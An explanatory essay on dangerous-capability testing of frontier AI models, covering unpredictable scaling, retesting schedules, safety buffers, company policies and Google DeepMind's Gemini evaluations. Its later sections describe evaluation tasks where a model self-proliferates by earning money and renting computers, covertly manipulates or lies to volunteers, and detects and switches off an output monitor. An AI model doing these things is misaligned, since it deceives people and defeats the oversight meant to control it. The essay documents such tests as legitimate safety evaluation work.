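# Testing each new frontier AI model for dangerous capabilities, and preparing defences before those capabilities arrive

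## The argument for testing early and testing every new model

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause large-scale harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a defended computer network. Since 2023, developers, governments and independent groups have run these tests, mostly on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The results help a company decide whether to release a newly trained model, to whom, and with what safeguards (refusals, monitoring, limits on access). They also help a government decide whether to prepare for something that last year's models could not do.

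Two papers set out most of the reasoning. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers test for dangerous abilities before, during and after training, focusing on harms on the scale of tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that governments should eventually require such testing, largely because dangerous abilities can appear without anyone planning them.

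### Why nobody can read a model's abilities off its design

An engineer can calculate from the drawings what load a bridge will bear, but the developer of a language model cannot calculate in advance what the model will be able to do. The developer chooses an architecture, a body of text and an amount of computing power, then trains the model to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Abilities such as translating Farsi or finding a flaw in a program may or may not form during this training, and nobody writes them in.

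A model's average error at its prediction task tends to fall smoothly and predictably as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Particular skills improve less smoothly. Anderljung and colleagues list modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi among those that improved suddenly as models grew.

How often does this happen? Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to 46 standard tasks that earlier researchers had given to models of increasing size. In the good case, a model's performance y on a task follows a simple curve,

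y = a · exp(c · x) + b,

where x measures how badly the model predicts a sample of text held back from training. A developer can then fit a, b and c on small, cheap models and read off the performance of a large one. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) behaved this way. On the rest, performance fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped, showed no trend, or was too noisy to fit. Small changes in the set-up also mattered: one question set gave a clean curve in one team's experiments and an up-and-down one in another's.

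The 39% figure needs some care because it rests on the results of a single earlier study, none of the tasks was a dangerous one, and the 28 irregular tasks include some with noisy results as well as some with sudden leaps. Lourie and colleagues allow that better methods may make performance more predictable. But *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still described reliable prediction of task performance from scale as an open challenge.

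Some of the leaps in capability may also be artefacts of scoring. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) points to earlier work in which a jump under one scoring rule became a smooth rise under another. For example, if a task has ten independent steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes about 11% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes about 60%. Gradual progress on the steps can therefore look abrupt when only finished tasks are scored. Someone who had measured the steps might have seen the change coming, and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews experiments in which simpler, smaller-scale tasks did predict later abilities. But the danger could still rise abruptly, because an attacker needs to finish the whole task.

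Developers also improve a model after its main training run, by refining it further or letting it use more computing power while it works on an answer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that improvements increasingly come from these later techniques. As a result, according to research reviewed in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), models with similar computing power behind their initial training can differ widely in what they do. Even a regulator who knew exactly how much computing power went into a model's initial training would therefore know only roughly what the model could do. Users find further improvements after release. OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and many months passed before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step, an ability it had in some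 sense had all along, improved its answers considerably.

### An evaluation, step by step

If a model's abilities cannot be deduced, someone has to measure them. This work starts with a description of the harm and of who would cause it, written well before anyone questions the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares the path to harm to a ladder. Every actor starts with some rungs in place, such as money, training, equipment or accomplices, and a model may supply a few more. The danger depends on how many rungs are still missing, so the same model can be harmless in a novice's hands and dangerous in a state laboratory's. A useful description therefore names the actor, the harmful outcome, the obstacle that the model would remove and the obstacles that would remain.

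Biologists might judge that a novice who wants to make a pathogen is held back mainly by a lack of hands-on laboratory skill, because written instructions are of little use to someone who has never handled a culture. Running that scenario for real would be unethical, so evaluators use a proxy task, a safe and measurable substitute for the harmful one. They might test whether the model can guide a beginner through the same techniques on a harmless organism. Proxies can look quite different from the danger. To study manipulation, for example, Google DeepMind built a game called "Make-me-say", in which a model must get an unsuspecting human conversation partner to say a word chosen in advance.

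The next step is elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, computing budget or further training to bring out the best that a model can do. Without it, a low score means little, because the model may have refused the question, misread the format or lacked a calculator. A score is a lower bound on ability, and better elicitation brings it closer to the model's true ability. Anderljung and colleagues call elicitation something of an art and compare a model to a carpenter, whose abilities depend partly on the tools available.

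The evaluators then score the result. Anderljung and colleagues argue that a capability should count as dangerous only if it significantly raises the risk above what people could already manage without the model. A model that recites facts available in any library scores high but adds almost no risk. Evaluators therefore need to compare the score with a baseline, such as the performance of beginners with only an internet connection, or of working experts.

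The next step after scoring is to compare the result with a threshold, a level of capability at which a developer or government has said in advance that it will act. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the AI companies that belong to this industry body, gives a typical example, the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Because this threshold is stated in words and a test produces a number, somebody has to judge which score corresponds to "significantly help". A cautious developer will act on a lower score, leaving a safety buffer between the result that triggers action and the capability that would be dangerous.

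Finally, Shevlane and colleagues suggest that a developer could act on a worrying result by pausing or delaying training, changing the training method, building a smaller model, restricting release, or tightening security against theft.

Each of these steps can break the link between the score and the danger. Validity is the degree to which a test result supports the conclusions people draw from it about real-world danger. The Frontier Model Forum divides it into two requirements. The test has to measure the ability it claims to measure, and that ability has to be reliable evidence about the risk. "Make-me-say" could meet the first requirement and fail the second, because a model might be excellent at getting people to say "pineapple" but unable to get them to hand over their savings.

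### Kinds of test

Evaluators have five main formats to choose from, and a single innocent subject, growing baker's yeast, will do to illustrate them all.

The cheapest kind of test is a question set. The model answers hundreds of short questions, such as what temperature kills yeast, and a program marks the answers. LAB-Bench, which covers practical biology research, is a widely used example. In a long written task, the model might write a complete plan for raising a yeast culture from a packet, including what to do if nothing grows. A biologist then marks the plan against a checklist. In an agent task, the model does the work itself. It might receive a computer, a file of growth measurements and a broken analysis program, with instructions to repair the program and plot the results.

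The other two formats involve people working with the model. In expert probing, often called red teaming, an expert such as a microbiologist spends days questioning the model, following up weak answers and trying different approaches. An uplift study is an experiment that compares people who have a model's help with people who do not. For example, forty beginners might spend a week trying to grow yeast, half with the model and half with only the internet. At the end of the week, someone counts the living cultures in each group.

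Methods later in this list generally take more resources and give stronger evidence. The Frontier Model Forum notes that automated tests run quickly but give limited insight, while expert probing and uplift studies need more time and human expertise but come closer to real conditions. Developers therefore tend to use quick tests as a filter. If a new model scores consistently below an older one they have already judged safe, they may stop there. If it scores higher, they start the slower tests. The filter fails once a question set is saturated, meaning that models score so high that the test can no longer distinguish between them.

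### The argument in four claims

The case for testing early and testing every new model consists of four separate claims, and someone could accept three of them and reject the fourth.

Building a test takes time because evaluators must consult specialists about the threat, write tasks, recruit participants and establish baselines. Outside testers also need access to the model and enough time with it, since a hurried audit may give false assurance. A developer that starts this work when the model is finished will have a product ready to sell before it knows whether the product is dangerous. Something like this happened in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The safeguards were a reasonable response to that uncertainty,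 but the companies still did not know whether the models could provide such help.

Testing early models helps show how quickly an ability developed. Suppose a model scores 60% on a hard test that no earlier model has taken. The ability might have grown gradually over three years or appeared last month, and these histories call for different degrees of alarm. Shevlane and colleagues therefore want tests that span a wide range of difficulty, so that evaluators can follow progress towards the danger point. Advocates of early testing should acknowledge a tension in their argument. They argue that every model needs testing because abilities are hard to predict, but they also hope to predict the next model's abilities from past scores. If abilities often jump, testing each model matters more, but past scores are a less reliable guide to the next model. Early results are still useful, if only because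 they show whether a given ability has changed smoothly so far.

Evaluators need to repeat a dangerous-capability test that a model has failed, because the result covers only that model, with those prompts and tools, on that date. Its successor may have the capability, and a better prompting method can make the result out of date even for the same model. Shevlane and colleagues therefore recommend testing at regular intervals during training, again before release, and again afterwards if the developer updates the model or gives it new tools.

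A warning is of little use unless it precedes the harm by at least the defence's lead time, which is the time from the decision to build the defence until it works at scale. The time available depends partly on how fast a capability spreads from the first developer to everyone else. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues observed that other groups commonly matched a new result within one or two years. Outside researchers took about two years to reproduce and publish AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Spread can also be much faster. The parameters of Meta's LLaMA, a language model shared only with approved researchers, appeared on public websites after about a week. Once a model's parameters are public, its developer can no longer withdraw it or keep its safeguards in place, so any remaining protection has to come from outside the model, such as patched software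 or controls on dangerous materials.

This last claim carries the most weight. If no defence could follow, the first three would justify a well-kept chart and not much else.

### Who runs the tests

Developers do most of the testing. They know how they built the model and have fuller access to it than anyone outside, but they have a stake in the results. Independent testers partly offset this risk of bias. The best known is METR, a non-profit that began as ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center. Before the wider release of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, the team tested whether those models could sustain and copy themselves without human help, for instance by earning money and renting computers.

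Britain and the United States each founded a government institute for this work in November 2023. The British one is now the AI Security Institute. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in October 2026. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Developers frequently gave it versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which helps testers elicit abilities that a refusal can hide.

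Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026) put the British institute's funding at almost six times that of CAISI, the American centre, and its staff at more than three times. Neither has direct regulatory powers. The US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026. ABC News's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reported that by November the centre had $10 million a year and no permanent leader. Unpublished warnings can still reach officials, but hospitals, software firms and other defenders cannot prepare for dangers they have not heard about.

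### Two doubts

When every model fails a test, the scores alone don't show why. The models may lack the ability, the tasks may be impossible as written, the elicitation may have been poor, or the tasks may have little to do with the danger. Evaluators could try the test on a dangerous model, but there may not be one, and Shevlane and colleagues liken the most ambitious attempts to create one on purpose to research that makes viruses more dangerous. Evaluators can check that human experts pass, and they can add easier tasks that current models manage, but it is much less clear whether such checks are enough to establish validity before any model passes. A pass can also mislead. CSIS cites a study in which a model greatly improved non-experts' written plans for recovering a virus, alongside a laboratory trial in which models made no significant difference to whether people completed the multistage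 work.

The other doubt is that early preparation may be wasted, because people have to guess what form the threat will take and may build tests and defences for a danger that arrives late, in a different form, or never. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too soon may entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Even Anderljung and colleagues, who want regulation, warn that premature rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology. Building a test commits people to far less than passing a law does, so the two need not start at the same time. When to start on defences depends on how long they take to build and how soon the danger will come, and a series of failed tests doesn't establish either.

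## How often to retest, and whether warning signs come first

A developer that keeps training a model after a test finds no dangerous capability needs a rule for how long to rely on that result. AI companies have published such rules in their safety policies since 2023. The best-known rules assume that tests will detect a precursor capability, a lesser ability expected to appear before the dangerous one, early enough for the company to act.

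These policies consist largely of if-then commitments, a term that Holden Karnofsky popularised in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. If a model has capability X, the company must have protections Y in place, and it will delay training or release until it does. The commitments don't depend on predicting when X will arrive, so people who expect dangerous models in two years can agree to the same policy as people who expect them in thirty. But someone has to notice when a model has X, which requires a testing schedule.

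### The first schedules

Anthropic (2023) was the first company to publish a policy of this kind. Its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023 and sorted models into AI Safety Levels, which loosely resemble the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its model Claude 2 at level 2. A model would need level 3 protections if access to it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and gather resources without human help. Anthropic promised to test for level 3 after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run, and also every three months.

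Effective compute is roughly the computing power a developer would have needed to train an equally capable model without any improvement in technique. If a company uses three times as much computing power as last year and its methods have become three times as efficient, effective compute has grown ninefold. Anthropic proposed to track effective compute through measures such as the model's average prediction error. Testing every three months was meant to catch gains from better fine-tuning and tools.

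Anthropic also aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, meaning that its tests should trigger at about one sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin. The buffer has to be larger than the testing interval because a model that only just misses the trigger may have four times the effective compute by the next test, which would use up a fourfold buffer. With a sixfold buffer, the model would be at about two-thirds of the dangerous level.

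Nobody knew how to place a real test exactly sixfold below a danger, so Anthropic built caution into the scoring. For self-replication, it sketched five sample tasks that should each take a human expert two to eight hours. A model would pass a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks would trigger the next level.

If the level 3 protections were ready at that point, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. If they weren't, it would pause and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it would write new tests before resuming. Even in 2023, Anthropic allowed for the possibility that a model had already jumped the whole buffer and passed the danger point. In that case it would lock down access to the weights (the model's trained parameters), and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

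OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, set a tighter interval, with new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic advance. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a looser one, with the company aiming to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The company also promised "early warning evaluations" with an adequate buffer but did not say how large. By the arithmetic above, the buffer would have to be larger than sixfold.

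### From fixed intervals to judgement

METR compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine covered how often to test. By then OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tied their tests to events. OpenAI's rules covered every frontier model it planned to release, any internal system that worked on its own and substantially advanced the frontier, and any existing model whose conditions of use changed a lot, such as when OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune it. Google DeepMind assessed each new frontier model for its first outside release, and later versions if they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. The South Korean company Naver kept closer to the older style, aiming to test every quarter, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold.

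Anthropic kept its fourfold trigger until early 2026 but lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six. It used a calendar interval because it had no measure of how much fine-tuning and better prompting had improved a model. It also introduced a quick preliminary check, and tested a model further only if the check showed it was "notably more capable" than the last fully tested model.

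Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this scheme on 24 February. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on what its models can do, what protections they have, and whether their benefits justify the risks. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It does the same within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. The timing rule no longer mentions compute. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in great detail, ahead of time, which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

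Anthropic also changed the "then" half of the commitment. In 2023 it promised to pause whenever its ability to build larger models outran its safety measures. It now separates its own plans from a set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow alone. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

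The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's new public list of safety goals contains no hard commitments. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewritten policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

It is reasonable to prefer judgement to fixed multiples. If improvements increasingly come after the main training run, as Bengio and colleagues found, a schedule based on compute will miss some of them. But an outsider can check whether a company tested after six months much more easily than whether a new model was "significantly more capable", and the people judging that have an interest in launching the model. Anthropic has partly addressed this by allowing its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request an outside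 review of a Risk Report since April 2026. Otherwise, the policy requires such a review only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk.

### How many months a buffer gives

A buffer is a factor, and anyone planning a defence needs to know what it amounts to in months. The easiest scale to use is a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. If the time horizon doubles every D months, and the developer acts at a level B times below the dangerous one, then

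warning = D × log2(B) months,

because log2(B) is the number of doublings between the trigger and the danger. Suppose a model would become dangerous once it could complete 32-hour tasks, and the developer acts when it can complete 8-hour tasks. This buffer is fourfold, or two doublings. If the time horizon doubles every eight months, the developer has 16 months of warning. If it doubles every four months, the developer has eight, and evaluators have reported doubling times near both figures. To get the 16 months back at the faster pace, the developer would have to act when the model could complete 2-hour tasks, which is a sixteenfold buffer.

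The developer may also learn of the crossing late. If it tests every T months, the warning can shrink to D × log2(B) − T. A defence with a lead time of L months therefore needs a buffer of at least

B = 2^((L + T)/D).

If a defence takes a year to build and tests happen every three months, the buffer is a factor of about 3.7 at an eight-month doubling time and 13.5 at a four-month one, because halving the doubling time squares the buffer. If progress speeds up during the warning period, a buffer based on the earlier doubling time will be too small.

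The same arithmetic shows how much warning time Anthropic could lose by moving from testing every three months to every six. Its 2026 policy illustrates an ordinary rate of progress with a ninefold increase in effective compute over a year. At that pace, a sixfold buffer lasts about 9.8 months. Testing every three months would leave at least 6.8 months after the discovery, and testing every six months would leave at least 3.8. The fourfold compute trigger wouldn't help, because effective compute would take about 7.6 months to quadruple and the six-month test would come first. These figures hold only if the buffer was sixfold and stayed so.

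A larger buffer lowers the trigger, so harmless models will set it off more often. A company that pauses for several of them will probably stop taking its own tests seriously, which is a reason not to make the buffer very large.

### The chance of missing the crossing

The analysis so far assumes that a test always detects when a model has crossed the trigger, if sometimes late. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) ask what happens if tests can miss it. They place danger on a single scale. The newest model has a true level y, which nobody knows, and the threshold is y*. Each test checks for a particular level. A model always fails tests for levels above its true level, and it may also fail tests for levels below it, for instance because of poor elicitation. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which the model passes a test,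 so it can be too low but never too high.

Let k be the sensitivity of the tests, meaning the rate at which they catch a dangerous ability per unit of the scale. Now cut the stretch between y* and y into n thin slices. The tests aimed at any one slice have a chance of about k(y − y*)/n of catching the model. The chance that every slice misses is (1 − k(y − y*)/n)^n, which approaches exp(−k(y − y*)) as the slices get thinner. So the chance that the evaluators have detected the crossing is

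P = 1 − exp(−k(y − y*)).

With k = 0.5, the chance that the evaluators have noticed is 39% by the time the model is one unit past the threshold, 63% at two units and 92% at five. With k = 2, the chance is 86% at one unit and 98% at two.

Bova and colleagues worked through cases on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. Evaluators using the less sensitive set of tests had just under a 10% chance of never noticing the crossing, and when they did notice, they were on average 1.5 units late. Tests four times as sensitive cut the delay to 0.5 units. Bova and colleagues then lowered the sensitivity to 0.1 above level 6, as if the evaluators had run out of money for harder tests. The chance of missing the crossing rose to 40% for the weaker tests and about 10% for the stronger ones. When they moved the threshold above level 6, both sets missed the crossing more than 80% of the time.

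The opposite mistake is to put all the effort into tests above the threshold. Evaluators then see almost none of the progress towards it, and may conclude that the danger is remote and cut the budget. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the money between tests near the current frontier and harder ones. They also warn that starting late is expensive, because evaluators must build more tests in less time and know less about where to aim them.

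The formula also gives the chance that a safety buffer will work, if y* is set at the trigger, below the danger level, and the scale is measured in doublings of task length. A fourfold buffer is then two doublings long. With that buffer, the chance of noticing that a model has reached the trigger before it becomes dangerous is 63% with weak tests (k = 0.5) and 98% with stronger ones (k = 2). With the weak tests, a sixteenfold buffer raises the chance from 63% to 86%. Slower progress gives defenders more months after a detection, but under this formula it doesn't make detection more likely.

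Bova and colleagues say that these values are only for illustration and that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. For example, an AI model that is excellent at hacking and poor at biology has no single level of danger. The formula with constant k also treats each slice as an independent chance of detecting the danger. If one flaw, such as a bad prompting method, hides the ability on every test, the tests all fail together and the true odds of detection are worse. The value of k is also unknown. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, another independent testing group, and found it hard to infer a sensitivity from either. Their mathematical model is useful for seeing which changes help, such as extending the tests past the threshold, but much less useful for putting a percentage on a real testing programme.

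### When the precursor does not come first

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, doubt that evaluators can count on a precursor at all. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, set out three scenarios:

- Warning in time: the precursor appears, a test catches it, and the developer installs protections before the dangerous capability arrives.
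- Tests too infrequent: the precursor does appear first, but the gap is smaller than expected, and the dangerous capability arrives before the next scheduled test.
- No warning period: the dangerous capability arrives without the precursor having appeared beforehand.

More frequent testing can catch warning signs that infrequent tests would miss, but it doesn't help if the dangerous ability appears at the same time as the warning sign. Barnett and Thiergart suggest this could happen if one underlying change produced both. Suppose that finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it both depend on keeping track of a long chain of reasoning. A training method that improved such reasoning could make a model good at both within the same training run.

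Barnett and Thiergart's companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), sets out the assumptions behind using precursor abilities as warning signs. The precursor must be necessary for the dangerous ability, since otherwise a model could get there by another route. The evaluators' tasks must measure the precursor properly, and the elicitation must be good enough to bring it out. The gap in compute between the precursor and the dangerous ability must be wide enough to fit a test. Barnett and Thiergart accept that some abilities probably come in a fixed order. For example, a model will likely manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But they argue that nobody can rigorously justify such claims yet, and that there may be too few generations of models before the danger arrives for forecasters to build a track record. Lourie and colleagues' finding of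 irregular scaling gives some support to this argument, because without a clean curve nobody can say how wide the gap will be.

Better tools can sharply raise a model's test scores without any new training, which is a problem for retesting schedules based on compute. In the CyberSecEval 2 tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw in software. Researchers on Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. Effective compute counts only what goes into training, so a rule based on it alone would not have triggered a retest. The original testers had made no real effort to draw out the model's full ability, and a developer who had tried hard the first time would have seen a smaller gain. Still, the case suggests that a safety buffer should allow for the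 largest improvement that better tools might bring, as well as for the growth in compute between tests.

Defenders of thresholds have a good answer to the objection that precursors may not come first, which is that evaluators can choose precursors that are unavoidable steps in the dangerous task. For example, a model that can break into a network by finding a new flaw must be able to find new flaws. Such a precursor cannot arrive after the danger, although the two may arrive at the same time. It remains uncertain how far ahead the precursor will arrive, and whether the step really is unavoidable. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to show that a step is unavoidable for misuse by people, whose methods specialists can study. They are much more doubtful about a model acting on its own, which might find routes that no human had considered.

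A developer can also test the finished model before releasing it, even if no precursor gave warning. Barnett and Thiergart concede that a sufficiently thorough test at this stage could catch a sudden new capability in time to prevent misuse. The test would come too late if thieves had already stolen the weights, or if the model had already caused harm during training or internal use. Warning from precursors therefore matters most for security against theft and for controls inside the company, which the developer has to install before the dangerous model exists. It also matters for defences outside the company, because withholding a model gains time only until another developer builds a similar one.

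The real disagreement between the two sides is over what to conclude from a clean set of results. Suppose, in Bova and colleagues' model, that evaluators think a new AI model has a 20% chance of being two units past the threshold and an 80% chance of being below it, and their tests find nothing. If k = 2, the chance that it is past the threshold falls to about 0.5%. If k = 0.5, it falls to about 8%. If k = 0.1, it is still 17%, so the evaluators have learned almost nothing. Defenders of thresholds think that good elicitation and a generous buffer make a clean result strong evidence that a model is below the threshold. Barnett and Thiergart think that developers have not justified that confidence.

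Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators make developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, have outside experts review the justifications, and stop development where these are inadequate. They also think many of the assumptions cannot currently be well justified, so a strict regulator would have to stop much frontier development immediately. Supporters of if-then commitments want to avoid that, and would rather start with imperfect thresholds and improve them. Companies have been far more willing to sign up to this approach.

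### What the law requires, and who gets to test

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and a code of practice describes how companies that sign it can comply. Under the provisions that METR quotes, signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They may continue only if they find the risk acceptable, and they must act if they can reasonably foresee that it will soon stop being acceptable. Their methods for eliciting a model's capabilities must be at least state of the art. Signatories must therefore look ahead to the next tier, which requires the kind of forecast that Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can yet make reliably.

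California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It must describe how the company defines and assesses its thresholds, and how it reviews those assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. This gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, but each developer still chooses its own thresholds. Anthropic handles the law's requirements in separate compliance documents, so loosening its Responsible Scaling Policy didn't necessarily reduce its legal duties.

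The US federal government has relied on developers to volunteer for testing. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a framework for testing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House finished the framework by the August deadline. The tests are supposed to take place before a model's public release.

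Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on voluntary agreements with developers to get models before release. According to The Indian Express, reports in September 2026 said that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. The institute said in a letter that month that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model. In October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't give a full list of the models, and ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

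A delay like this shortens the warning time by the same amount. If the time horizon doubles every four months and the buffer is fourfold, a two-month wait uses up a quarter of the eight months of warning. Narayan said he was very confident that the British testers would keep their access, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

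## Google DeepMind's 2024 tests: can a test be valid before any model passes it?

Every rule about when to retest assumes that the test can detect the capability. This is hardest to check while every model still fails. Google DeepMind was in that position in late 2023, when it first tested its Gemini models for dangerous capabilities. The company has since published results in most of the same threat areas for several later generations, so it is now possible to ask what the early failures meant.

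Google DeepMind summarised its first results in *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on Gemini 1.0. In her July 2024 talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Mary Phuong, a researcher at the company, explained the methods and was frank about their weaknesses.

### The four areas and the first results

For cybersecurity, the researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text. Gemini had a command line and had to work alone. For persuasion, volunteers talked with the model while it tried to win their trust, manipulate them covertly, keep up a lie, or openly argue them into something against their own interest.

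The third area was self-proliferation, in which a model keeps itself running without an owner by earning money and renting computers. The tasks included setting up an email account and a Bitcoin address, building a product that people would pay for, and editing a podcast so that a celebrity seemed to ask for donations. Phuong's team also tested whether the model could do simple training runs or implement a research paper from scratch.

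The last area was self-reasoning, a model's ability to notice and change its own circumstances. In one task, the model had to write an angry email containing a swear word while a monitor blocked swear words in its output. The model could succeed only by detecting the monitor and switching it off.

Gemini 1.0 did poorly. Its strongest versions solved various entry-level hacking challenges, but every version struggled with challenges that needed longer exploration and planning. On most of the self-proliferation tasks, the agents were not close to succeeding.

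### How a failing model can still produce a number

When all the scores are zero, evaluators cannot tell whether the next model will also score zero. Phuong described three ways to measure partial progress, and called them initial work on a problem that very few people were studying.

Evaluators can split a task into milestones and estimate an agent's chance of completing the whole task from its success rate on each one. Suppose a task has five milestones, and an agent given a clean start on each passes them 90%, 80%, 50%, 20% and 10% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.7% chance of completing the task. The agent will probably fail all of ten full attempts, but the evaluators now know which milestones it fails most often. The estimate assumes that the agent does as well on a late milestone after its own messy work as it does from a clean start, but the agent may do worse.

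Alternatively, a person can help by choosing the best of several actions the agent proposes at each step. When that fails too, a person can solve the task while the evaluators calculate how likely the agent would have been to take each of the person's actions.

Evaluators can measure all of this help in bits. Picking the best of N proposals supplies about log2(N) bits, so picking the best of eight supplies about three. A demonstration to which the agent assigns probability p supplies −log2(p) bits. An agent that needs b bits in total would succeed without help roughly once in 2^b attempts. If one model needs 20 bits for a task and its successor needs 10, their unaided chances are about one in a million and one in a thousand. Both would almost certainly fail ten ordinary attempts, and the evaluators would miss a thousandfold improvement. Phuong hoped to plot the number of bits over time and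 predict when a model would need none.

The demonstration method tends to make a model look further from a capability than it is, which matters for safety. An agent may be able to solve the task in many ways that the person didn't demonstrate, so its true chance of success is at least p and may be far higher. If there are a thousand equally likely solutions, using a single demonstration overstates the help needed by about 10 bits.

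### A steep trend and some short forecasts

Phuong reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which followed Gemini 1.0 Ultra within two or three months, scored about 20% higher on most of the tests and about 10% higher on some of the persuasion measures. The researchers then spent a few weeks trying to raise the scores through better elicitation and gained roughly another 30%, more than the new model had added.

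Phuong concluded that her team needed harder tests and clear thresholds. She said the existing tests were "definitely not at the threshold" where drastic action would be justified, and that their link to the threats was very rough. The tests could show that models were improving, but passing them would not have shown that a model was dangerous.

In late 2023 Google DeepMind had also asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, when frontier models would reach certain critical levels of capability. The forecasters expected models to reach some of these levels in 2025 or 2027.

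### The same threats in later Gemini models

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra protection. It also sets a lower "alert threshold", which serves as the company's safety buffer. Under *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, a model that reaches this threshold may reach the critical level before the company runs the tests again.

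The first alert was for cybersecurity. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a significant increase in Gemini 2.5 Pro's ability to help with cyberattacks. Although the model was below the critical level, Google DeepMind responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. Five months later, its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges designed for an experienced professional, up from 6 for Gemini 2.5 models.

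Expecting this, the company had already commissioned a harder set of 13 challenges, each simulating a whole attack from reconnaissance to a second break-in deeper in the network. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and Google DeepMind took this as confirmation that the model was below the critical level. So within two years of Gemini 1.0, the company was again reassuring itself with a test that its newest model could not pass. The following year, Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the cyber alert threshold but fell short of the critical level, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' documents.

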